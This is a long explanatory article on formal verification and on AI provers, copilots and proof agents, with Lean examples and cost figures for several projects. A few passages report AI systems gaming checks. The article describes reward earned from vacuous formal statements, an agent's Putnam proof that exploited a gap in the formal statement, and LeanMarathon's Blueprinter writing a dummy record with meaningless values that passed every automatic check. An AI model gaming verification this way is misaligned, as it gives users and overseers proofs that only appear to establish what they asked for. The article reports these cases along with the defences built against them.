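# How AI provers and copilots are changing the skills formal verification requires

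## What did formal verification require of people before AI could write proofs?

Formal verification means proving that a program or a mathematical claim meets a precise statement, with a computer checking every step. A proof covers every input the statement allows, not just the ones somebody thought to test. Engineers have used it on an operating system kernel and a C compiler, and mathematicians use it on proofs too long or intricate for referees to check with confidence. Until about 2025 these proofs came from a small number of specialists, who wrote them largely by hand over months or years, but AI systems can now write them too.

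Their main tool was the proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. People write statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks the proofs. The program also kept track of the proof and automated some routine steps, but the person had to supply the argument.

### A short proof in Lean

Joining two lists gives a list whose length is the sum of the two lengths. In Lean, where `++` joins lists, that claim and a complete proof of it look like this:

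```lean
theorem length_join {α : Type} (xs ys : List α) :
    (xs ++ ys).length = xs.length + ys.length := by
  induction xs with
  | nil =>
    rw [List.nil_append]
    rw [List.length_nil]
    rw [Nat.zero_add]
  | cons a as ih =>
    rw [List.cons_append]
    rw [List.length_cons]
    rw [ih]
    rw [List.length_cons]
    rw [Nat.succ_add]
```

The text before `:= by` is the formal statement, the exact claim that the proof establishes. The lines after it are tactics, commands that perform one or more proof steps. While a person writes them, the editor shows the proof state, which consists of the remaining goals and the assumptions available for proving them. According to *Interlude*, a chapter on tactics in the textbook *Functional Programming in Lean*, a tactic either fails with an error or turns a goal into zero or more new goals. If there are no new goals, that part of the proof is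 finished.

The proof is by induction. Every list is either empty, `[]`, or an element `a` in front of a shorter list `as`, written `a :: as` in Lean. So it is enough to prove the claim for the empty list, and then for `a :: as` assuming it holds for `as`. This assumption is named `ih` here. The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal using a known equation, such as `List.nil_append`, the lemma that joining the empty list to `ys` gives `ys`.

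| Tactic | What remains to prove |
|---|---|
| `induction xs` | Two goals, one for `[]` and one for `a :: as` |
| *Empty list* | `([] ++ ys).length = [].length + ys.length` |
| `rw [List.nil_append]` | `ys.length = [].length + ys.length` |
| `rw [List.length_nil]` | `ys.length = 0 + ys.length` |
| `rw [Nat.zero_add]` | Nothing |
| *Longer list, where* `ih : (as ++ ys).length = as.length + ys.length` *is available as an assumption* | `(a :: as ++ ys).length = (a :: as).length + ys.length` |
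| `rw [List.cons_append]` | `(a :: (as ++ ys)).length = (a :: as).length + ys.length` |
| `rw [List.length_cons]` | `(as ++ ys).length + 1 = (a :: as).length + ys.length` |
| `rw [ih]` | `as.length + ys.length + 1 = (a :: as).length + ys.length` |
| `rw [List.length_cons]` | `as.length + ys.length + 1 = as.length + 1 + ys.length` |
| `rw [Nat.succ_add]` | Nothing |

These steps follow one of the twelve Lean proofs in *Proofs of the equality length(xs ++ ys) = length(xs) + length(ys)* (2024), a page of worked examples. Another proof is the single tactic `simp`, which simplifies a goal automatically, and a third just names `length_append`, a lemma already in Lean's library. Someone who knew the library could prove in one line what took a beginner eight rewrites.

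When no goals remain, the proof must still pass the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks finished proofs and that users have to trust. Tactics build what the Rocq Prover manual calls a proof term, a full record of the argument in a simple core language, and the kernel confirms that this term proves the theorem as stated. A buggy tactic can therefore waste a user's time, but the kernel will reject the faulty term it produces. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, amounts to a few hundred lines of code. Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside the theorem once the kernel has accepted it.

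People rarely wrote a long proof from top to bottom. They marked missing parts with a placeholder (`sorry` in Lean, `admit` or `Admitted` in Rocq) and filled them in later. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that a theorem gets its blue marks even if a lemma it depends on still contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this dependence, but no command can confirm that the formal statement says what its author meant.

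### Tools that do the proving themselves

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, next to the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets it. The programmer usually also has to give each loop an invariant, a property that stays true from one iteration to the next and that the correctness proof relies on.

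Suppose a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, with a counter *i* and a running total *s*, both starting at 0. The specification is that *s* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 at the end. A suitable invariant is that *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2 after every pass. It holds at the start, since both sides are 0. Another pass adds *i* + 1 to the total, and *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) equals (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, so the invariant still holds. When *i* reaches *n*, the invariant becomes the specification. The solver does this algebra, but the programmer has to supply the invariant. If the solver fails, the programmer sees which condition it could not prove and adds hints or intermediate lemmas until it succeeds, rather than working through a proof state tactic by tactic.

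This kind of automation saves a lot of labour where it works, but the team that verified seL4, an operating system kernel, did almost all of the proof work interactively in Isabelle. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains that interactive proof, unlike static analysis and model checking, is not limited to particular properties or finite state spaces. The team used automatic solvers for one step, showing that the compiled binary matches the C code.

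### What three large projects cost

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy's project wrote and proved correct in Rocq; the CompCert website reports that it gained qualification in March 2026 for avionics software on ATR 42/72 aircraft. The largest of the three projects was mathematical. The Kepler conjecture holds that no packing of equal balls is denser than the familiar cannonball pyramid. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof in 1998, the referees wore themselves out without fully certifying it, and Hales launched a formal proof that a large collaboration finished in 2014.

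The seL4 figures below come from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* and from Klein and colleagues. The CompCert figures come from Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, and those for the Kepler conjecture come from Hales's *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024).

| | seL4 (2009) | CompCert | Kepler conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the proof | 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500 | About 5,900 lines of compiler algorithms, written in Rocq | A 300-page text and three computer programs |
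| Formal proof | 200,000 lines | About 32,000 lines, in a development of 42,000 | About 500,000 lines |
| Effort | 20.5 person-years, plus 2.2 to build the kernel | About 3 person-years, compiler included | About 20 person-years |

Proving seL4 correct took 20.5 person-years, about nine times the effort of designing and writing it. Nine of those person-years were start-up work on frameworks, tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues thought a similar proof for a new kernel would take about six.

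CompCert took much less work, probably in part because of how Leroy set it up. He wrote the compiler in Rocq's own language, so he didn't need a separate logic to connect the code to its specification. Finding a good assignment of variables to processor registers is hard, so he left the program that searches for one unverified and proved only a simple checker that inspects its output. The compiler kept growing, and in *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) put the total at 50,000 lines and four person-years.

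Whether this was expensive depends on the comparison. Klein and colleagues calculate that seL4 cost $362 per line of code, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of a standard security certification, which gives weaker assurance. But most software never faces such a certification. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) calculates from the seL4 figures that each line of code took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day, and argues that for most systems the expected cost of bugs was lower than the cost of proving their absence. That seems to explain why the method stayed mostly in research projects.

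### The seven tasks

The work in these projects consisted of seven tasks: writing specifications, choosing definitions, planning proofs, finding lemmas, writing tactics, maintaining proofs, and auditing what was proved. The tasks overlapped, and people moved back and forth between them.

Even for a compiler, whose output should do what the source program does, writing the specification took judgment. Leroy found that requiring exactly the same behaviours was too strict. C leaves some evaluation orders open, so a compiler may pick one, and it may also delete a division by zero whose result the program never uses. In his notation, *S* ⇓ *B* means that program *S* runs with observable behaviour *B*. He required that, for every *B* that is not a crash or similar failure, if the source has *S* ⇓ *B*, then the compiled code has *C* ⇓ *B*. This guarantee applies only when the compiler produces code,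 so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy acknowledges this and leaves the problem to ordinary testing.

A poor choice of definition can create far more work than it saves. The Kepler proof has to enumerate certain planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Its formal version defined a planar graph as anything generated by a particular algorithm, which Hales had designed around 1993 with no thought of formalization. The data structure stored the same information several times, so the team had to prove many lemmas showing that the copies stayed in agreement. Another part of the project used a different notion of planarity, so somebody had to prove how the two were related. Hales calls his own share of this work very unpleasant, and in retrospect would have done it differently.

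Planning means finding a way to prove the theorem and dividing the proof into pieces that people can prove separately. Hales's original argument divided space into regions so complicated that his revised text was nearly 600 pages long. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a better way of dividing space, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. Hales's book became the project's blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits a large proof into small lemmas and shows which depend on which.

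Much of the planning for a proof about a program is finding invariants. One stage of CompCert moves a program's many temporary variables into a processor's few registers and some slots in memory. Two variables may share a location if the program never needs both at once, so the obvious invariant, that each variable always equals the contents of its assigned location, is false. Leroy's invariant requires equality only for variables whose current value the program may still use. Once he had found this invariant, the rest of the proof was routine checking of cases.

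People also had to search for lemmas. Using a known theorem generally requires citing it by its exact name, and Hales writes that searching took up much of the time people spent composing proofs. He recorded about ten thousand of his own searches. A larger library gives people more to build on but also more to search through. Mathlib, the main community library of formalized mathematics for Lean, holds more than 200,000 theorems in over 2.2 million lines, according to *Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026).

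The list example shows on a small scale what writing tactics involves. Its last step moves a "+ 1" from one place in a sum to another. Mathematicians wouldn't normally write this step down, but the formal proof needs a line for it and the name of a lemma. Large projects had so many such steps that people wrote their own shortcuts. The Hanoi group in the Kepler project built a large collection of tactics, some with Vietnamese names, and Hales had macros that generated long proof scripts from a few keystrokes.

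Proofs need maintenance when the program or the library changes. Small optimizations to the seL4 kernel that took a day to write needed two or three days to verify. A new feature called reply capabilities, which sped up a common kind of message between programs, touched less than 5% of the code but broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. The repairs took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

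An auditor has to confirm that the finished theorem is the intended one and that nothing improper went into its proof. For the Kepler conjecture, Hales and colleagues list the steps: rerun the scripts, read the definitions behind the final statement, look for unapproved axioms, and inspect the proof system itself, on the assumption that somebody may have cheated. Only a small part of this requires specialized mathematics. The weakest point they identified was a single statement translated by hand from Isabelle into HOL Light.

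### Where the time went and what was hard to learn

The best breakdown of effort is for the seL4 kernel, where the proofs took far more work than the specification. The abstract specification took about four person-months, while the proofs specific to the kernel took 11 person-years. Eight of those years went into showing that a detailed executable model follows the abstract specification, and 80% of that work was establishing invariants. An invariant has to hold after every kernel operation, so each new one required many more proofs. CompCert shows a similar imbalance in lines of text, with 76% in the correctness proof and 10% in the definitions of the languages involved.

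None of these projects measured tactic writing separately from planning and lemma search, but writing tactics, with the constant searching that interrupted it, probably took the most time overall. Hales was a partial exception, because each week he asked whether revising the mathematics or formalizing the existing proof would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end he always concluded that revising would. But he was formalizing a new proof that had never gone through normal refereeing, which is harder than starting from a polished one.

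The evidence on learning times is mostly testimony. Kleppmann writes that such proofs required PhD-level training and makes what he calls a wild guess that a few hundred people in the world could write them. Kevin Buzzard, a professor of mathematics, recalls in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a record of discussions among Lean users, that as a learner he was stuck for a while on proving that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. He obviously understood the mathematics but lacked fluency in tactics and knowledge of the library, which probably took newcomers the longest to acquire before they could contribute anything.

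Good judgement about definitions and invariants may take even longer to develop, since a bad choice can go unnoticed until someone has built months of proof on it. But a newcomer could work for years without it. In the Kepler project, senior members fixed the definitions and lemma statements, and after that a proof of any lemma moved the project forward, regardless of who wrote it or how they found it.

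## How do AI provers and copilots work, and which tasks does each take over?

Proving lemmas whose statements were already fixed was the natural task to give machines. A copilot is an AI tool that suggests proof steps or lemmas while a person writes the proof. An AI prover is a model trained to produce complete proofs of given formal statements. A proof agent is a general AI model that edits files, runs the proof assistant and repairs errors over many steps. Researchers developed these tools in roughly that order, and by autumn 2026 proof agents had overtaken most specially trained provers.

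### Why a kernel suits machine learning

Training a model requires a way to tell its good outputs from its bad ones. A proof assistant's kernel can check formal proofs automatically, whereas judging an essay or an informal proof takes a person or a second model, which can also be wrong. The summer-school lecture *From Chatbot to Proof Agent* (Stoskopf, 2026) lists other advantages of formal proofs: the proof state is text that a program can read, tactics are commands it can run, every step gets immediate feedback, and anyone can recheck the finished proof without the model that wrote it.

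A proof checker makes even an unreliable model useful, because nobody has to search through thousands of wrong proofs for the few correct ones. If a model has probability *p* of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.001, that is about 3% for 32 attempts and 99.97% for 8,192. Researchers therefore report the number of attempts, written pass@*k*, alongside each score. A score at pass@8192 is a much weaker claim than the same score at pass@1.

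But the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement matches what its author meant. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* illustrates this with the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A faithful version is `∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p`. A bad version assumes instead that `p` is prime and that `p = 4`. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true, and Lean accepts a two-tactic proof of it. A model rewarded for accepted proofs would get full reward for this one.

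### LeanDojo and Lean Copilot: suggesting the next step

A small example from Stoskopf's lecture is useful for comparing the designs. If *x*² + *y*² = 2, then *xy* ≤ 1, because (*x* − *y*)² is never negative and so 2*xy* ≤ *x*² + *y*² = 2. In Lean the whole proof is one line, `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]`, where `nlinarith` is a tactic for inequalities and `sq_nonneg` is the library lemma that squares are never negative. Someone who sees the argument immediately may still not know either name.

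Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023), in *LeanDojo*, set out to automate this kind of recall. Their LeanDojo software extracted 98,734 theorems from Lean's mathematical library, with the proof state before and after each tactic and the lemmas each tactic used. On this data they trained a prover called ReProver, which works as follows:

1. It converts the current proof state *s* into a vector *f*(*s*), a list of numbers, and compares it with a stored vector *f*(*p*) for every lemma or definition *p* that the theorem is allowed to use, about 33,000 on average. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, *f*(*s*)·*f*(*p*) / (|*f*(*s*)| |*f*(*p*)|).
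2. It adds the 100 highest-scoring lemmas and definitions to the text of the proof state, cutting off whatever does not fit.
3. A small language model with 299 million parameters reads the result and proposes several tactics.
4. Lean runs them. Tactics that fail drop out, and the rest produce new proof states. The search then continues from the most promising state, until no goals remain or ten minutes have passed.

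Both models were trained on human proofs. The retriever learned to score lemmas near 1 if people had used them in a given state and near 0 otherwise, and the language model learned to reproduce the tactic a person had written there. Lean's checks guided the search but were not used in training.

In 2023 ReProver proved 51.2% of the test theorems. The same design without retrieval proved 47.6%, so retrieval helped a little. GPT-4 proposing the tactics proved 29.0%. Mathematical libraries contain many nearly identical theorems, which a model can prove from memory. Yang and colleagues therefore built a harder test in which every proof needs at least one lemma that no training proof had used, and ReProver's score fell to 26.3%. It also proved 26.5% of miniF2F, a benchmark of school and olympiad competition problems.

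*Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) brought the same model into the Lean editor. When a user types `suggest_tactics`, Lean tries the model's suggestions in the background, drops any that cause errors, and lists the rest with the goals each would leave. The user can click a tactic to insert it. `select_premises` lists lemmas that may be relevant. `search_proof` looks for a complete proof by adding the model's suggestions to Aesop, an existing search tactic that otherwise uses a fixed set of rules. On the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, `search_proof` automated 74.2% of the proof steps on average, compared with 40.1% for Aesop alone, and a person had to enter 2.08 steps per proof instead of 3.86.

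These tools partly took over two tasks, finding lemmas and writing tactics. Song and colleagues expected models to fail on truly novel theorems, so they left the mathematical ideas to the user.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2: splitting a theorem into subgoals

A language model can also do part of the planning, by outlining a proof before anyone fills in the details. Researchers had tried this by 2023, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, built its training on it. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, started from the observation that DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, could reason about mathematics in words but was poor at writing complete Lean proofs. So they asked it only for an outline. It analysed the problem in ordinary language and then wrote the main steps in Lean, with a placeholder for each proof. For the inequality above, an outline might look like this:

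```lean
theorem product_bound (x y : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 2) :
    x * y ≤ 1 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (x - y) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : 2 * (x * y) ≤ x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h3 : 2 * (x * y) ≤ 2 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` states a subgoal, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, derives the conclusion from the last one. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters, trained for Lean, then tried to replace each `sorry` with a proof, which could use the earlier subgoals as assumptions. Here `sq_nonneg (x - y)` proves `h1`, and `h2` follows from `h1` by expanding the square. When the smaller model replaced every `sorry`, the result was a complete proof of the theorem.

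This procedure was mainly a way to produce training data. Ren and colleagues picked out problems that the small model could not prove in one go but whose subgoals it could all prove. They attached each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning and used a few hundred such examples to teach a 671-billion-parameter model to plan in words before writing Lean. They also used expert iteration, in which the current model attempts problems that no earlier version has solved, every proof that Lean verifies goes into the training set, and the next model trains on the enlarged set. The subgoals served as extra, easier problems, because the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

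The last stage was reinforcement learning. In each round the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, and a proof earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Training then made proofs more likely if they scored above the average for their problem. If Lean accepts 8 of the 32, for example, the average is 0.25, so an accepted proof counts for +0.75 and a rejected one for −0.25, before scaling. If all 32 fail, every score equals the average and nothing changes, which is probably why the team chose problems that were difficult but solvable for the model. Early on, the proofs often departed from the model's plan, so the team added a reward for including every planned step, which helped most on complex theorems.

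The finished model proved 82.4% of miniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts at each and 88.9% with 8,192. On PutnamBench, a collection of formal statements from the Putnam undergraduate competition, it proved 49 of 658. It could plan the proof of a single theorem, find lemmas and write tactics, but someone else had to supply the formal statement.

### AlphaProof: learning from machine-translated problems

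Formal statements to practise on are scarce because few people write them. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company produced more for AlphaProof, which predates DeepSeek-Prover-V2, by using a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A second network then searched through possible proof steps to prove or disprove each statement. It learned with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had earlier mastered chess and Go, and trained on each proof that Lean verified so that it could go on to harder problems. Training lasted for weeks and covered millions of problems.

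A wrong translation does limited harm here, because a proof of the wrong problem is still a correct proof, and if the translation makes the problem false, the model can still disprove it. But Stoskopf warns, about a similar pipeline, that degenerate statements spoil the training data. A model could earn a lot of credit from statements like the one about primes equal to 4.

AlphaProof could also keep learning while it worked on one hard problem. It generated variants of the problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the successes until it found a full solution. For the inequality above, a variant might fix *y* = 1 or replace 2 with another number. Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion among Lean users three days after the announcement, argued that this training was probably a powerful part of the system. Independent attempts waste effort because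 no information passes between them, and the branches of a tree search share only the opening steps of a proof. Training changes the network, so a trick that works on one variant becomes available in every later attempt.

At the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, though some solutions took up to three days and contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the six problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof did the planning, lemma finding and tactic writing. AlphaProof's translator was good enough to produce practice problems, but DeepMind apparently did not rely on it where the meaning of the statement mattered.

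### Proof agents: edit, check, read the errors, retry

A proof agent consists of a general model and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands, stores its files and decides when to stop. It needs no training for a particular proof assistant. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are general coding agents that people also use for proofs. The agent reads the file and the current goals, edits the proof, runs the proof assistant, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the proof is complete or the budget runs out.

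On the small inequality, an agent might first try `linarith`. Lean would report an error because the goal doesn't follow from the assumption by linear reasoning. The agent might then search Mathlib for a lemma about squares, find `sq_nonneg`, and write the line that works. The error message affects only the next attempt, as part of the text the model reads. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isn't a training signal like the one AlphaProof had.

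*Agentic approach for neural theorem proving in Rocq* (Baudart, Gallego Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, on formal versions of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. The agent was given a set of Rocq tools and a prompt asking for a team with an expert mathematician, a computer scientist, a verification expert and a devil's advocate. It started 141 subagents, made 12,427 tool calls and solved 10 problems in 5,542 lines of Rocq. The run cost $5,279 and took 51.6 hours, of which 17.7 were active computing. About half the compilations failed, and the agent then worked from the error messages. Rocq's standard automation did not solve any of the 12 problems.

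*Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026), the write-up of the run, takes this as a sign that general agents can work across proof assistants without training for each one, since Rocq has received far less attention from AI developers than Lean. One of the ten proofs, for a problem about a two-player game (A3), needed a second session because the agent's first proof had exploited a gap in the formal version of the game.

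A proof agent can edit any file in a project, so it can also restate a lemma, change a definition or repair a proof that a library update has broken. It can technically attempt all seven tasks, most of which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could not attempt.

### How agents complete longer proofs

Small error rates add up over a long proof. Stoskopf calculates that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only about a 7.7% chance (0.95^50) of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Long proofs therefore depend on catching mistakes soon after they happen.

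A prover can give its model direct access to the proof state. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple harness from Meta in which Lean returns its errors and the remaining goals after every edit. The model can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and try out fragments of a proof. With Gemini 3 Flash and $20 per problem, the Meta harness solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems. An older harness that rewrote the complete proof after each round of feedback solved 18 with the same model and budget. Without the tools for searching, looking up definitions and trying fragments, the Meta harness solved 49, and adding back almost any one of them recovered most of the loss.

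Results also depend on how often the model's transcript is summarized. After a set number of turns, h1 replaces the transcript with a summary of verified progress and failed ideas. It solved 72 of the 100 problems with ten turns between summaries, but only 50 with one turn and 60 with 200. The harness also has to keep the model working after a failed attempt. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of a PhD qualifying exam, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 63 problems without h1's prompt and Lean tools and 73 with them. The full h1 harness, which starts another round whenever the checker rejects a proof, solved 83. Successful h1 runs took up to 95 hours, and the longest proof had 7,124 lines.

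h1 works on a single file with a single agent. A research paper can need hundreds of lemmas that depend on each other, and a change to one definition may break proofs far away. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, deal with this by dividing the work among many agents that share one blueprint. The blueprint is a Lean file in which every lemma has its formal statement, the same statement in ordinary mathematical prose, and a sketch of its proof that cites the lemmas it needs. The agents all run on Codex with GPT-5.5, in four roles:

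- **Blueprinter.** It reads the paper and writes the whole plan, with a placeholder for every proof.
- **Target-Reviewer.** It compares the main theorems in the blueprint with the list of theorems that people asked for, and reports any mismatch. It cannot edit anything.
- **Worker.** It receives one lemma whose dependencies already have proofs. It checks that the statement makes sense, looks for a counterexample where that is cheap, and then tries to prove it. It cannot change the formal statement, and can add helper lemmas only directly before it.
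- **Refiner.** It reads the reports and repairs the plan, for example when a Worker has shown that a lemma is false as stated.

Proving begins when the Target-Reviewer has no more objections. In each round, every lemma that is ready goes to its own Worker, and the Workers run in parallel. An automatic gate checks contributions before they enter the shared file. The file must compile, the citations in the prose must match the dependencies that Lean finds, and every lemma must be of use to a later one. The last rule is meant to stop agents from proving results unrelated to the paper. Because each Worker can edit only its own region, 135 of their contributions went into the file without conflict.

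LeanMarathon formalized all seven main theorems it was given from two recent papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total. The three runs cost $257, $189 and $624 at list prices. Much of the work was on steps covered only briefly in the papers. One proof of about 62 lines became roughly 84 lemmas, and a calculation described as routine became about 14. A Worker also found a real gap in one of the published proofs, which the Refiner closed. Aristotle, Harmonic's commercial agent, received the same two papers and left the hardest parts unproved after more than 40 hours on one and 24 on the other.

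The agents also audited statements. Lean defines the sum of a divergent series as 0, so an upper bound on a sum can hold even when the series diverges. One main theorem had this defect until an agent reported it and the Refiner added the assumption that the series converges.

An earlier version of LeanMarathon spent about twelve days on one of the two papers without proving any of its main theorems. Its Refiner could not see the paper and invented lemmas that the paper never used. Its Workers were allowed to give up on a lemma if they estimated that the proof would be too long, and they often did so. Zhang and colleagues changed both rules and started again, and the new version finished in about three days. That is good evidence that the rules matter, but the researchers made both changes after watching the system fail on this same paper, so the success on the other paper is better evidence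 of how the system would do on new work.

LeanMarathon also failed on a third target, OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which relies on algebraic number theory that Mathlib mostly lacks. The Blueprinter wrote a dummy record in place of a number field and filled in the key step with meaningless values. This passed every automatic check but proved nothing of interest, and the run stalled when later steps needed the real objects. LeanMarathon can take over planning, lemma finding, tactic writing, proof repair and some of the auditing, but it needs a library that already contains suitable definitions.

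Moalla and colleagues note that OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem with a much larger team of about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. They add that formalizations on the scale of Fermat's Last Theorem also need agents working in parallel across many files.

### The strongest systems in autumn 2026

Results on PutnamBench show how quickly the field moved. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with downloadable weights and no extra training for Lean. In the table, the results for Goedel-Prover-V2 and Aleph Prover come from *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the result for Seed-Prover 1.5 comes from Stoskopf, and the rest come from the systems' own papers. Ganguly and colleagues collected the costs for Seed-Prover and Aleph, and the Seed-Prover figure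 is a third party's estimate.

| Date | System | Model | Problems proved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Trained for Lean | 49 of 658 | Not given |
| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | Trained for Lean | 86 of 672 | Not given |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | Trained for Lean | 580 of 660 | About $300 |
| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | Closed | 668 of 672 | $74, for a later score of 672 |
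| October 2026 | h1 | General (GPT-5.5) | 672 of 672 | $17.86 |
| November 2026 | EUREKA | General (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 670 of 672 | $0.17 |

EUREKA's cost includes failed attempts. It proved 85.7% of PutnamBench on its first run at each problem and the rest by restarting from saved work. It did almost as well on program verification tasks that came with a specification. Before EUREKA returns a proof, a separate program confirms that the user's statement is unchanged, rejects placeholders and unusual axioms, and rechecks the proof with the kernel.

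Many Putnam problems have public solutions, which a model may have seen in training. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad is a better test because it took place after some of the models involved were released. h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems, for about $8 each. General models also prove new results. h1 settled eight of 236 research conjectures listed as open, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that on 1 August OpenAI released results by its then unreleased model Astra on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs.

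Specialized provers have lost most of their advantage. On FATE-X, h1 with the inexpensive general model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 problems, while Leanstral 1.5, Mistral's model for Lean, solved 34. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, the same setup solved 50, as many as AlphaProof, for under $0.30 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaProof, because *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which supplied the problems, ran it as a 3-billion-parameter model with search only, without the learning on problem variants that had helped it at the olympiad.

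Some evidence still favours specialized provers. In AlphaProof Nexus, which combines the two approaches, Gemini agents write and revise proof outlines and call AlphaProof on individual gaps, while other models rank the outlines to decide which to develop further (*OEIS Open*, 2026). On five open Erdős problems, h1 with the same Gemini model succeeded in 82.5% of its attempts at $121 per success, against 76% at $317 for Nexus. But Nexus also solved a sixth problem, on which all sixteen h1 attempts ended in Lean timeouts. Across 707 problems, Moalla and colleagues found only one other that a purpose-built workflow solved and h1 with a comparable model did not, and a newer general model then solved it.

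Specialized provers now seem likely to be useful mainly as tools for general agents to call, and most people will probably do without one. It is also getting harder to distinguish provers from agents. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) points out that Seed-Prover 1.5 was trained to call tools, which makes it both. The leading general models may also have received some of the same specialized training, but the companies behind them disclose little about how they train them.

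EUREKA's weakest result came from StochBench, a set of 450 graduate-level statements about random processes. It proved 111 of the 114 statements that used existing definitions. The other 336 concern objects that Mathlib does not define, so the properties of those objects had to be listed as assumptions. EUREKA proved 243 of these. Ganguly and colleagues think that missing definitions explain most of the difference.

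## How much human work went into the large formalizations done by AI?

In four projects from 2025 and 2026, AI systems wrote most of the Lean code for major theorems: the strong Prime Number Theorem, the best sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, Fermat's Last Theorem, and a bound on the gaps between primes. The companies involved reported that the first three took days or weeks, but those figures cover only the last stage of the work. People had spent years on some of the material the AI started from.

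### The strong Prime Number Theorem

The Prime Number Theorem states that the number of primes up to *x* is close to *x*/log *x* when *x* is large. The strong version gives a more accurate estimate, with a tight bound on the error. In January 2024 the mathematicians Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao started a project to prove the ordinary version and related results in Lean. Kontorovich designed the blueprint, and volunteers took on individual lemmas, some of them software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, participants at a workshop in June 2025 spent five eight-hour days on the remaining lemmas, and Kontorovich then added the last step. The project took about 18 months.

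In September 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. announced that its agent, Gauss, had formalized the strong Prime Number Theorem in three weeks. Math, Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem* reports about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions. On its project page, the company credits Gauss with most of the statements and proofs, but also mentions "targeted human scaffolding and review of key lemmas and strategies".

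When Lean users asked what this meant in practice, Poiroux (2025) answered for the company in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*. People had written the blueprint, although a language model drafted some of its informal proofs. Gauss worked mainly from the simplest lemmas towards the main theorem. When it could not prove a lemma, it produced an analysis of the failure. Sometimes its Lean version of the lemma was wrong, sometimes the step was too big, and sometimes the blueprint contained a mistake. A mathematician then corrected the text or added intermediate statements. One lemma about an antiderivative needed so many of these that it has its own branch of the dependency graph. People also checked the most important Lean statements by hand, because Gauss sometimes used a lemma it had mistranslated.

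That is fairly close supervision. Adam Topaz, a mathematician in the discussion, thought most of the blueprint's lemmas would be left implicit in an ordinary proof. Poiroux agreed that the blueprint was dense, but said Gauss had improved during the project and could handle larger steps towards the end.

Gauss also started with a lot of existing work. It generated four of the Lean files, but three others, including the one named after the strong theorem, came from Kontorovich and Tao's project. Those three files needed changes to a few statements, such as a different exponent, and Gauss repaired the proofs that no longer worked.

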